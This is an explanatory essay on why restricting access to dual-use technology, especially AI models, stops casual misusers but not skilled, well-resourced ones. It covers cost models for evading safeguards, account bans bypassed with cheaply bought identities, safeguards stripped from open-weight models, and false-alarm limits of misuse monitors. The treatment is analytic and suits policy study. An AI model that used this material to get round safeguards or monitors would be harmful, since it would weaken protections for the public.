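# The limits of preventing expert misuse of powerful technology by restricting access

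## What does it mean to withhold a capability, and from whom?

Dual-use technology serves both beneficial and harmful ends, often through the same function. A surveyor can map a building site with a camera drone, and a soldier can look for targets with much the same machine. Uranium enrichment is a more serious example, because the process that produces fuel for a power station can be carried further to produce the explosive material of a bomb. Governments and companies have tried to keep such technology from people who would do harm with it through licences, prices, identity checks, refusals and secrecy. These are all forms of access control, which means any rule or mechanism that determines who may use a capability. Access control turns away most people who would misuse a technology if it were easy, but it is much less effective against people with skill, money and patience. How much less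 effective depends on what exactly is being withheld, and from whom.

European Union law defines dual use more narrowly. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary of the regulation, a dual-use item is one with both civil and military purposes, and the controlled list includes nuclear materials, lasers, computers and telecommunications equipment. The regulation also covers surveillance tools that a buyer is likely to use for internal repression, even though these fit the civil-military definition poorly. A language model that writes fraudulent emails falls outside that definition, so the broader sense is the useful one for AI.

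### Capability, access, use, harm

Arguments about restriction often fail to distinguish four things: a capability exists, a person has access to it, that person uses it, and harm follows. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a 2021 case in which two researchers set a drug-discovery program to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In a few hours on a 2015 laptop, the program generated more than 40,000 candidates, some predicted to be more toxic than known chemical warfare agents. The capability existed and was widely accessible, because the researchers had built the program from public data and software. But to cause harm, a misuser would still need the ingredients, the laboratory skill to make one of the molecules, and a way to deliver it.

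Access to an AI system comes in degrees. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, the developer's decision about what to make available and to whom, from access, which also depends on whether people have the resources to run the system and can use it. Somebody without the hardware cannot run a model even if it is free to download. Similarly, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that a stolen recipe for training a model is worth little to a thief without computing power, data and engineers, although the thief may sell it to somebody who has them.

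*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) splits the step from access to use into three questions: whether a given system can serve a given malicious purpose at all, how well it serves that purpose, and whether anyone uses it that way in practice. A successful demonstration by friendly testers answers only the first question. An assessment of performance has to include cost and marginal uplift, which is what a technology adds to what a given person could already do without it. Observed use is the hardest to measure because people hide misuse, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that none is happening. Even when misuse occurs, it may not cause harm, as when a spam filter deletes a fraudulent email.

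### What each control checks

Officials deciding on an export licence consider the end-user, the destination country and the end use. They rely heavily on what the exporter tells them, but according to EUR-Lex, exporters must keep detailed records for five years, so they can be held to account later for a false declaration.

Banks and cloud companies use the name "Know Your Customer" for checks on who is asking for access and why. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets out a version for customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, in which the cloud company verifies their identity, compares it with international watchlists and asks them to document the project. The company can check identity against records, but there are few records of intent, so it has to judge intent from what the customer declares and later does.

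Refusals depend on the request, not the person making it. AI developers train a model to decline certain tasks, or run software that screens the questions and answers. These are safeguards, measures that make an AI system refuse, filter or report harmful use. They work poorly when the harm depends on context. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a user who asks how best to hack a particular network. A criminal and the network's own security staff might word that question identically. A provider can do somewhat better by watching an account over many requests and investigating accounts that keep producing suspicious material.

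A price excludes only people who are unwilling to pay it. Twitter, for example, said it introduced a monthly fee for automated access partly to cut off bots. Secrecy restricts knowledge to people whom an employer or a government has already admitted, and it ranges from a researcher's decision not to publish to a government secrecy order on a patent.

Another way to withhold a capability is to control a choke point. This is a scarce input, such as enriched uranium, that a misuser needs and an authority can watch or withhold. Inspectors track the material regardless of what anyone says about their intentions. Much of the export regime around the Chemical Weapons Convention works this way, restricting dangerous chemicals and their precursors more than information about how toxic they are. The nearest equivalent in AI is the specialised chip, and in October 2022 the United States put broad export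 controls on AI chips going to China.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Which of these checks an AI developer can carry out depends on where the model is stored. A model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training has set. With a hosted model, the file stays on the provider's computers. Users send requests to those computers over the internet and receive answers, so the provider can screen and log every request, close a user's account or withdraw the model.

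Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it. The developer no longer sees the requests, and users can remove safeguards or train the model further for their own purposes. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the safety filter was trivial to disable. Anderljung and Hazell point out in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that a developer cannot recall the file, even if severe harm begins to appear.

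*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, with staged release, hosted access, API access and downloadable models in between. A developer controls access to a hosted model only as long as nobody steals the model file.

### The ladder of misusers

Security specialists have long graded attackers, and their scales help answer the "from whom" question. In 2024 RAND published a widely reusable scale with five levels of "operational capacity" for people trying to steal AI models, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply it again. *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, covers both physical and computer attacks and grades attackers on their resources and the risks they will take. The 2012 risk assessment guide from NIST, the American standards institute,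 includes a scale for how much attackers worry about detection. None of the three scales has exactly the levels used below, and the fit between them is rough.

| Misuser | Skill | People and money for one operation | Patience | Fear of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Little or none | One person, spare change | Gives up at a modest obstacle | Will not risk prison |
| Motivated amateur | Some limited training | One person, up to $1,000 | Several days | Will not risk prison, but hides badly |
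| Professional criminal group | Experienced professionals | About ten people, up to $1 million | Several months | Accepts some risk of prison and works to stay hidden |
| Trained insider | Knows the organisation and its systems | Little money, but already inside | Varies | Varies; the employer already knows the name |
| State service | At the top, years ahead of public knowledge | From 100 people and $10 million to 1,000 people and $1 billion | A year to several years | Cares about exposure mainly where it would spoil the operation |

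A determined expert, meaning a skilled, resourced and persistent misuser, is in one of the last three levels. RAND also includes a lone professional, between the amateur and the criminal group, who is assumed to have several weeks and up to $10,000.

On the NIST scale, attackers with the smallest aims ignore the risk of detection. Concern rises among those with larger aims, then eases among those bent on destroying an organisation's core functions, who mind exposure only if it would stop them. Duggan and colleagues instead measure readiness to accept consequences, and attackers at the highest grade of their scale will accept prison or death. Duggan and colleagues also assume that people who act alone or in very small groups are unlikely to sacrifice themselves, though this is a judgement, not a finding. An identity check works partly by making people afraid of being identified, and both scales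 suggest that this fear is weakest in a few of the people one would most like to stop.

The dollar figures also need careful interpretation, because they describe operations rather than people. A capable gang that sends out untargeted attacks therefore counts near the bottom, and even the strongest states mount only a handful of operations at the highest level. The figures exclude infrastructure the attacker already owns. The level that contains criminal groups also contains disgruntled employees and well-resourced terrorists, who have little in common except that robust defence against them takes a similar investment. RAND concedes that a single scale simplifies these differences. Since the scale concerns break-ins at AI companies, its dollar amounts are not estimates of what, say, a biological weapon would cost.

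### Why withholding is incomplete

Legitimate users need the same function. A programmer who wants to repair a flaw in software has to find it, and so does a burglar who wants to climb through it. A persuasive marketing email and a persuasive fraudulent one come from the same skill. Anderljung and Hazell call the result the Misuse-Use Tradeoff: nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones. They express it as a product of ratios, which in plain words comes to this:

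(misuses ÷ uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a caught use)

A control is worthwhile when it prevents more harm than the value it destroys by blocking legitimate use. An early OpenAI tool for spotting AI-written text caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Suppose a misuse filter had the same rates, one request in a thousand was malicious, and a blocked request simply failed. The filter would be worthwhile only if the average misuse did more than about 350 times as much harm as the average legitimate use did good. Helping someone build a weapon that could kill thousands would easily exceed that threshold, but helping someone send spam would not. This calculation also averages over everyone who attempts misuse, and a filter that catches a quarter of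 them may catch almost none of the experts, who can keep trying.

Refusing everybody also weakens defence. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on AI for hacking and for defence against it, warns of an "offensive overhang", in which defenders lack tools that their attackers already have. It proposes varying access according to the danger of the capability and the trustworthiness of the defender. Low-risk tools would be freely available, while the most dangerous ones would go only to a few vetted organisations. Under verified access, the middle option, a provider would give a restricted capability only to users whose identity and purpose it had checked.

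Substitution is when someone blocked from misusing a technology switches to another supplier, tool, target or method. A hostile state or gang that a leading AI company turns away, for example, can use an open model slightly behind the best, steal the better one, or build its own if it has the means of a large intelligence service. Substitution is easiest when the thing withheld is information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some of the most valuable ideas in AI are compact enough to leak in a short conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. The problem is much less severe for some other technologies, such as those that need enriched uranium, which does not leak that way. Anderljung and Hazell grant that a rogue group could train its own toxin-predicting model, but they still favour restricting such models because they think it is better for fewer people to have the capability.

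### The Misuse Chain

In the same 2023 paper, Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, introduced a framework called the Misuse Chain, which places access control among the other things a society can do about misuse. The chain has three stages: someone acquires the capability to do harm, the misuse causes harm by some route, and others respond. People can intervene at each stage.

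Their example is the pornographic deepfake, a fabricated sexual image of a real person. At the capability stage, a company can block its image generator from producing sexual images and decline to release the model for download. Once an image exists, a social media platform can limit the harm by identifying it and stopping its spread. At the response stage, the company can close the maker's account and a court can punish the maker. This stage also includes repairing the rules. In 2019 a Harvard student used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho, and officials took them seriously until the student confessed. The US government's official comment portal later added tests to screen out automated submissions.

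Anderljung and Hazell prefer to act late in the chain where possible. A platform looking at a finished image knows far more about it than a developer guessing in advance what a customer might make, so late measures affect fewer innocent people. They would restrict the capability itself when the harm is very large, when the later stages offer little protection, or when somebody finds a narrow way to restrict it. Nuclear weapons are their clearest case, because little can be mitigated once one is in flight. Some early measures block nothing but make the later stages work better. For example, a provider can log what its model produced and for whom, which gives investigators somewhere to start.

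The chain does not separately account for how capable the misuser is. This matters most at the end of the chain, where prosecution is a serious threat to a fraudster but very little threat to an intelligence officer acting on orders in their own country.

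## Why do barriers that stop casual users fail against determined experts?

Software companies faced this problem long before AI companies did, when they tried to stop customers from copying programs, music and films. In *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software*, an essay from 2000, the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote that almost any countermeasure works against "Joe User", who has no special skill and wants a free copy of a film or an image editor. He wrote that none works against "Jane Hacker", who can take a protected program apart on her own computer and disable the part that protects it.

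Even a weak barrier can stop casual users. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, describes one in *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of a 2020 textbook on security engineering. In 1981 Anderson worked for a company that sold stock-control software to shops. Every few months the program displayed a fault number and a message to phone technical support. Support staff gave licensed customers a password that kept the system running, and sent a salesperson to everyone else. A customer who understood the trick could easily have got round it, but the person who saw the message was usually a junior clerk who made the call as instructed.

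Even copy protection has some effect, so "none works" is too strong. Schneier allows that a manufacturer can make Jane's task harder, and that secure hardware might delay professionals for a few years. A barrier's value depends on how much delay and expense it imposes on each kind of person. Experts lose less time and money because they can spread the expense, keep trying, share what they find and pass for legitimate users.

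### Who pays, and how often

People will try to misuse a technology when they expect to gain more than it costs to get past the barrier. Suppose it takes $2,000 worth of time and purchases to make an AI system do something it should refuse. Someone who stands to gain $50 will not bother, but a fraud group that can take $50 from each of 100 victims will, because the barrier costs the group only $20 per victim and leaves it $3,000 ahead.

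The group profits because it pays the $2,000 once. If it had to pay again for every victim, the barrier would stop it as surely as it stops the individual. In general, misuse pays when

number of uses × gain per use > one-off cost + (number of uses × cost per use)

The more often someone uses a technology, the less it matters that they had to get past a one-time barrier, such as an identity check at sign-up. Eventually, only the effort required for each use can still deter them. Spam filters require such effort because they examine every message, so a spammer cannot get past them once and for all. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that internet users would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in stopping it. Spammers are often professionals, so this type of barrier can limit even expert misuse when each use is worth very little.

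A barrier deters people much less when each use of the technology is worth a great deal to them. A government agency weighs the obstacle against the value of an operation, and RAND's scale of attackers includes operations costing up to $1 billion.

Another way to measure the barrier is by how long it takes to get past. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company might argue that an AI assistant is safe enough to release to the public. Its hypothetical developer pays testers to extract harmful answers from the assistant and records how many hours they need, adding a penalty for each time they would have lost an account. The developer then compares those hours with an estimate of how long people attempting the harm would persist.

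In this model, safeguards slow misusers down but do not limit what they can eventually achieve. Someone with a 10% chance of success after 100 requests still has that chance, but must also spend hours getting those requests past the safeguards. The risk falls because some people give up before they succeed.

Clymer and colleagues apply the argument only to novices, whom they define as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The same reasoning offers little reassurance about anyone else. If safeguards added 300 hours of work, a person working alone with 250 hours to spare would fail, but a criminal group of ten could do the extra work in less than a week. Clymer and colleagues also describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and the most uncertain is surely how long determined people will keep trying.

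Online games offer a better test of the cost model because sellers publicly advertise the price of getting past the barrier. Game companies put anti-cheat software on players' computers to block cheats, which are programs that, for example, show a player where opponents are hiding or take over the aiming. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 80 websites that sell cheats and tested the defences of 11 popular shooting games. It found cheats on sale for every game, at $10 to $240 a month. But prices correlated more closely with the technical strength of the defence than with any other factor examined, including the game's popularity, and cheats for well-defended games were out of service more often.

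*A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) also concludes that strong defences make cheating more expensive and troublesome without ending it. The correlation comes from only eleven games and cannot prove that the defences set the price, but it is what the cost model predicts.

### Trying again

A filter that stops 99 attempts in 100 works well against somebody who gives up after five tries, who has about a 5% chance of getting through. Somebody who makes 300 tries has a chance of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

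This calculation assumes that every try has the same chance and that nobody learns from the failures. But experts do learn from them, which raises their odds, and providers also learn, which lowers those odds. A provider of a hosted model can also close the account. Suppose each try carries a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of a ban. A single account then succeeds only about 17% of the time, because the ban usually comes first. A casual user with one name and one bank card will probably stop after a ban. An expert can open more accounts, and with ten the chance of at least one success is 84%.

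The average number of accounts an expert needs is roughly 1 + (chance of a ban ÷ chance of success), which here comes to six. A provider can raise that number by banning people faster or by making success rarer. If only one try in 1,000 succeeded, the average would be 51. The provider can also try to make each new identity more expensive, but market prices suggest that identities are still cheap.

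Many online services check new users by sending a code to a phone. The University of Cambridge tracks the prices that websites charge to receive these codes for fake accounts. Verifying a fake account for use in the United States or Britain costs almost as little as in Russia, while prices are high in Japan and Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification. The Jerusalem Post puts the typical price at less than 30 US cents and quotes Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, calling the costs "absolutely trivial".

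Stronger checks cost more to defeat. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of an online job market, found an advertisement seeking up to 100 new email accounts with phone numbers attached, at $12 to $15 each. It drew 87 applications. Another offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform and drew 35 applications. With these prices, the calculation above gives a rough estimate of what a ban is worth.

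| What the misuser buys | Price each | Six (the average needed) | Seventeen (for a 95% chance of success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone verification | Under $0.30 | Under $2 | About $5 |
| New email account with phone number | $12–15 | $72–90 | $204–255 |
| Verified financial account | $150 | $900 | $2,550 |

None of these prices is for an account with an AI company, and the chances of success and of a ban are invented. The advertisements show what buyers offered, not what they paid. The comparison between rows is therefore more reliable than any single figure. Replacing a text-message check with a serious identity check multiplies the misuser's bill by about 500. That could push the bill above the $1,000 budget of a motivated amateur on RAND's scale, but it would still be a minor expense for a criminal group with $1 million.

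Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed online communities where people can misbehave without harming their reputation because anyone can drop one name and take another. They found that a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members until they have earned some trust. An AI company could do something similar by keeping its riskier functions from new accounts. But this would also restrict every honest newcomer, and an expert who plans months ahead can wait until the restrictions end.

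Switching between accounts may itself be detected. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that a stream of new accounts can create unusual patterns for the provider to detect. It also cites a sophisticated campaign that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, countered partly by identifying and banning the accounts involved. The 84% figure assumes that losing one account leaves the other nine untouched. If the provider can link all ten and close them together, the figure falls back to about 17%.

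Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, up from the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. The totals cover every kind of breach, including use from unsupported countries, and a person banned on ten accounts is counted ten times. The increase could reflect more misuse, more users, better detection or the same people coming back. Only about 3.5% of the bans led to an appeal, as would be expected if many of the accounts were disposable, although honest people also give up. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, roughly one for every nine or ten appeals.

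### One break, many users

An expert who breaks a barrier can also let others past it. Schneier's larger worry was that Jane, the expert, would write a program that repeated her work at the click of a button and give it to Joe, a casual user. A barrier that only one person in a million can break may then be open to everybody. Schneier therefore argues that most systems have to withstand the smartest attacker, even when the typical attacker is not smart.

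*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, developed the idea. It used the word "darknet" for all the ways people pass on digital goods, from friends swapping discs to file-sharing programs. (The word now usually refers to hidden websites.) The paper assumes that some fraction of users will get any widely distributed item in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and if it interests them, and that fast connections link those people together. If all three assumptions hold, it hardly matters that 99.9% of customers cannot break the protection, because one person can break it and the rest can then get unprotected copies.

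Biddle and colleagues also described a weakness that engineers call "break once, break everywhere", in which what an attacker learns by breaking one copy works on all the others. Their main example was the scrambling system on DVDs. After somebody worked out how to undo it, the method spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although American law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools. A stronger design would force the attacker to start over with each copy.

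People needed little encouragement to share programs. Anderson recalls hobbyists who stripped the protection from new programs for fun and raced to put the results online. Some paying customers also used the stripped versions because they were easier to back up and often more reliable.

When one person breaks the copy protection on a file, the damage depends on how quickly copies spread. Biddle and colleagues reasoned that even sophisticated protection would be useless if everyone interested could get a copy instantly. Weak protection would be highly effective if people shared only within small, isolated circles, because somebody in each circle would have to break it again. Real sharing fell between these extremes, and they had some evidence that authorities could slow it. Legal action made Napster, the first popular file-sharing service, block copyrighted songs from its central index, and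 users left as the selection shrank. On Gnutella, a later network with no central index, a tiny fraction of computers supplied most of the files, which gave lawyers a short list of targets. But Biddle and colleagues expected copying among friends to continue whatever the courts did.

Unlike an unscrambled film, which stays unscrambled, a game cheat can stop working when the game company updates its defences. Sellers therefore offer subscriptions, and their customers put up with interruptions. In terms of the earlier formula, updates turn a one-off cost into a recurring one. The market is still large. Collins and colleagues estimate from web traffic that 30,000 to 174,000 people a month buy from the sites they studied, bringing in between $12.8 million and $73.2 million a year. Presumably few of those buyers could have written a cheat themselves.

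Sharing methods mostly explains how casual users get past a barrier that should have stopped them. It matters less for experts, who can get through without help and may have good reasons to keep their methods private. Hobbyists publish to impress each other, but a state service that published its method would alert the other side to the flaw, which could then be repaired.

### Experts look like customers

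A provider that monitors for misuse has to find a few misusers among many honest users. A service might have a million users, 100 of whom are misusers. A filter that catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else would flag 90 misusers and 9,999 honest users, so fewer than 1% of the people flagged would be misusers.

Most people guess a far higher number because they overlook how rare misusers were to begin with, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this idea to software that detects computer break-ins. Its example is a small office network that produces a million log entries a day, including ten from each of two break-ins. Even a detector that never missed a break-in would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine.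 At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Missing some break-ins changes these proportions little. At the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms would still be genuine if the detector caught only 70% of break-ins.

Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit what a detector can do. A security officer who finds that nearly every alarm is false will soon stop checking.

Test scores for AI filters can mislead in the same way. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) notes that misuse is rare in the real world but common in a test designed to study it, and that a provider can stop or examine only a small share of harmless traffic. The paper's test measures how much misuse a monitor catches while wrongly flagging fewer than 10% of harmless cases. That is a sensible way to compare monitors, but a live service that wrongly flagged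 10% of its million users would have about 100,000 people to investigate.

Filters in actual use do much better than the 1% in the example. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that flags 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. A first check that uses little compute screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate check that uses more, so a false alarm at the first stage does not automatically lead to a refusal. If the imaginary service wrongly flagged 0.05% of its honest users and still caught 90% of misusers, about 15% of the people it flagged would be misusers, which is a high enough share for a human team to work with.

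However, the 0.05% is a rate per exchange with the model, not per user. If alarms occurred at random, an honest user who sends 200 messages would have nearly a one in ten chance of triggering at least one. Providers therefore have to decide how many alarms justify action. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond, since responding to every alarm is too expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless.

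Further checks help a great deal when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose the service in the first example ran a second filter, with the same error rates, on everyone the first had flagged. The second filter would flag 81 misusers and about 100 honest people. But the two filters' mistakes are probably related. A toxicologist whose questions trigger the first filter will tend to trigger the second for the same reason. Repeated checking therefore clears people who were flagged by accident, but not those whose daily work resembles misuse.

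Determined experts are hard to distinguish from legitimate specialists. They know the field's vocabulary, ask sensible questions and can describe a believable project, perhaps because they once worked on a real one. Casual misusers are more likely to ask openly for what they want. A filter can therefore have a high overall detection rate even if it misses every expert. For example, if 95 of 100 misusers were casual and five were experts, a filter that caught 90 of the casual misusers and none of the experts would have a detection rate of 90%.

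This makes the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, Anderljung and Hazell's comparison of the harm a control prevents with the good it prevents, less favourable than the averages suggest. The filter in the first example blocks 111 honest people for each misuser it catches, so it is worthwhile only if the average misuser would do more than 111 times as much harm as the average honest user would do good. If the misusers were all experts and the filter caught only 5% of them, the figure would be about 2,000. Experts may well do enough harm to justify even that, but the honest users the filter blocks are not average either, since many would be security engineers, toxicologists and others whose work protects people. Anderljung and Hazell add that keeping academics away from advanced models reduces outside scrutiny of those models.

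Honest users also want to know when a company has blocked them. After a backlash, Anthropic promised in June 2026 to tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Such a notice lets a legitimate researcher complain or go elsewhere, but it also shows a misuser which attempts have failed. Anderljung and Hazell argue that controls of this kind often work best when few people know the details, much as speed cameras work best when drivers do not know where they are. A company that keeps those details secret will find it harder to keep the trust of its honest customers.

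### When the provider keeps the machine

Copy protection runs on the attacker's own computer, which is an unusual handicap. The University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* explains that someone whose computer has a virus wants to remove it, whereas a player who installs a cheat helps the attack succeed.

An open-weight model is in the same position. Nobody can ban the person running it, so the first version of the calculation applies again, and 300 tries at 1% give a 95% chance of at least one success. Once somebody has removed the safeguards, others can copy the altered model as they would a film. *OllamaDrama* (2026) set up a decoy AI server without access controls and found that some intruders used it to download models from which other people had already removed the safeguards. The argument from copy protection therefore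 applies to open-weight models too, except that running a large model takes far more expensive hardware than playing a film.

Hosted models are different because they run on computers the provider controls, where users cannot copy them. Schneier's essay describes how some game companies held the final rounds of certain tournaments live at trade shows, on computers the companies trusted. Anderson argues that "kids with debuggers" will always break a protection scheme eventually unless some critical part of the program is kept where they cannot copy it. From the early 2010s, the software industry moved much of its product onto its own servers and sold subscriptions, and Anderson writes that the issue of copy protection then went away.

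A provider that keeps the software on its own machines can monitor its use and repair its safeguards, which a seller of discs could not do. *Identify As A Human Does* (2024), a paper on catching cheats in shooting games, notes that detection is easier on the game company's server because the server records the actions of every player. The developer imagined by Clymer and colleagues updates its model and filters every 24 hours to close newly discovered gaps, so a way round the safeguards works only until the next update. It pays people who report such methods, and buys them on black markets whenever they are cheap enough for a novice to afford.

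Repairing barriers works best against methods that people share, since the provider can read the same forums they do. This does a lot to keep Joe from using the methods that experts like Jane find. It does less to stop Jane if she keeps her method private and uses it so rarely that the provider never notices.

The software industry's success with subscriptions is also a poor guide to preventing misuse, because the industry's goal was to get people to pay. Running programs on company servers achieved this by limiting access to people who had paid. But someone who misuses a hosted AI model may also be a paying customer. Keeping the model on a server prevents customers from copying it, but doesn't reveal what they intend to do with it.

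The comparison with game servers is too optimistic for a similar reason. *Identify As A Human Does* observes that a cheat has to outperform other players to win, and that this performance appears in the records. Someone misusing an AI model does not have to beat anyone. If an expert asks a question that an honest professional might have asked, and receives the same answer, the record looks ordinary.

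The provider of a hosted model also cannot take back an answer once a user has received it. Television companies had a similar problem when they scrambled their broadcasts. Scrambling kept out people without a subscription, but Biddle and colleagues noted that a subscriber with a video-capture card costing about $100 could record and share anything they had paid to watch. A ban can still interrupt a fraud that needs the model every day for months, but it does little if the misuser needed only a few answers and already has them. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that require only a small number of requests.

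Copyright owners could also tolerate many failures, since a software company can lose many sales to piracy and still prosper. Anderson quotes Bill Gates saying in 1998 that as long as people in China were going to steal software, Microsoft wanted them to steal Microsoft's, and would work out later how to collect the money. An AI provider can similarly tolerate some spam, but not a misuse that could kill thousands of people the first time it succeeds.

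## Is it true that any capability that exists will be used?

Restricting access matters only if somebody wants to get past the restriction. Many people who doubt that restriction can work believe somebody always will want to, because any capability that exists will be used. That saying combines three claims: people will build whatever they can, somebody will use whatever exists, and people will misuse at scale whatever they can misuse.

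People built email, used it and filled it with spam. Several governments built nuclear weapons, and the United States used them against two Japanese cities in August 1945, but no country has used one in war since. So a person can believe that a technology is unstoppable without believing that anyone will do harm with it, or expect some harm without expecting much.

### From von Neumann to the "technological imperative"

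The mathematician John von Neumann, then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made a famous statement of the idea in his magazine essay *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955). He expected that within a few decades energy might be as free as air and people would be able to control the climate, and he wrote that "once such possibilities become actual, they will be exploited". He suggested that spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over an ice field could melt it and change the local weather, for about the sort of investment that had built the railways. The main difficulty was predicting the results, and he thought science was rapidly overcoming it.

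More than seventy years later, no government has tried to melt an ice sheet. This does not quite refute von Neumann, because his claim depended on being able to predict the results in detail, which no one can yet do. It does count against the idea that people build whatever they can pay for. But that idea is hard to test because it sets no date, so its defenders can always answer that the thing has not been built yet.

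Von Neumann also argued that banning particular technologies would not work. He thought the parts of science were so intertwined that only a halt to all technological progress would be enough in the long run. Useful and harmful techniques lie close together, and people who had tried to keep military science apart from open science had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. Countries would have a reason to cheat because a banned technique would have military value, so somebody would have to enforce the ban worldwide. An authority capable of that could exist only if the world had already solved its political problems. He also thought a ban would go against the whole spirit of the industrial age, and would be imaginable only after the disasters it was meant to prevent had happened.

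These are reasons to expect that dangerous technology will be developed, but much weaker reasons to expect that people will use it for harm. Von Neumann did not treat harm as inevitable. He warned that what could be done was no guide to what should be done, and he hoped for new political arrangements and "patience, flexibility, intelligence", all of which would be pointless if every capability led automatically to its worst use.

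In the 1960s, critics of technology turned the idea into an accusation. Hasan Ozbekhan, a planner in California, subtitled *The triumph of technology* (1967) "'Can' Implies 'Ought'". This reverses an old principle in ethics, that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Ozbekhan complained that planners had started to treat feasibility as a sufficient reason to do something. The physicist Dennis Gabor is usually credited with the bluntest version, that whatever can be made will be made. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul went further and argued that modern technology had become a system that expands regardless of anyone's moral judgement.

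People often call the claims of Ozbekhan, Gabor and Ellul the "technological imperative", but the three men made different points. Ozbekhan described a bad habit of reasoning that planners could give up. Gabor made a prediction without giving a mechanism. Ellul gave a mechanism, but it concerns the direction of a whole civilisation and does little to predict whether anyone will misuse a particular tool. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner uses the phrase to mean that a technology needs its surroundings rearranged before it will work, as cars need roads and fuel. None of these ideas gives a reason to expect misuse of a given capability.

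### The range of human motives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that for almost any act, however immoral or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it. A capability available to enough people is therefore likely to be used. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he imagines that physicists had found an easy way to cause a nuclear explosion using only glass, metal and a battery. Cities could then be destroyed without a war, because among the millions of people able to do it, some would be extortionists, some would want revenge, some would be deluded, and a few would just want to see what happened. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too the "apocalyptic residual".

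The argument does not apply to every capability, and Bostrom does not say that it does. He contrasts two cases in which a semi-skilled team of five works for a year. If the team builds one bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, although the threat from a well-funded terrorist group would grow. If it creates a disease that could kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. The easier a harmful act is, the less damage each instance has to do for the total to become unbearable. Some groups have had the motive to cause such harm. Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

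Bostrom treats it as an open question whether any technology will ever combine such ease with such destructiveness, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none will. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and worries about relying too heavily on governance. The argument about motives can be right even if Hanson is right about the trend, because it also covers harms far smaller than the end of civilisation.

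### One chance in a thousand

The calculation used earlier for repeated tries at a filter also shows how much the size of the population matters. If each of N people or organisations has a chance p of misusing a capability in a given year, regardless of what the others do, the chance that at least one of them misuses it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each actor with the capability has an independent 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year, almost all of them behave well almost all the time. With ten such actors, the chance of any misuse in a year is about 1%. With 10,000, the chance is more than 99.99%, and there are ten misuses a year on average.

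| Capable actors | Each has a 0.1% chance a year | Each has a 0.001% chance a year | Each has a one-in-a-million chance a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 9.5% | 1.0% |

The risk of misuse grows with time as well as with the number of actors. If ten actors each have a 0.1% chance of misusing a capability in any given year, the chance of at least one misuse over 80 years is 55%. For 10,000 actors to be as safe as ten, each must be a thousand times less likely to misuse the capability. It is hard to imagine a vetting process that could show this about anyone.

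This is a good argument and its arithmetic is correct, but its inputs are open to dispute because the formula assumes that the actors behave independently, that their intentions don't change, that anyone who tries succeeds, and that nothing other people do will deter them.

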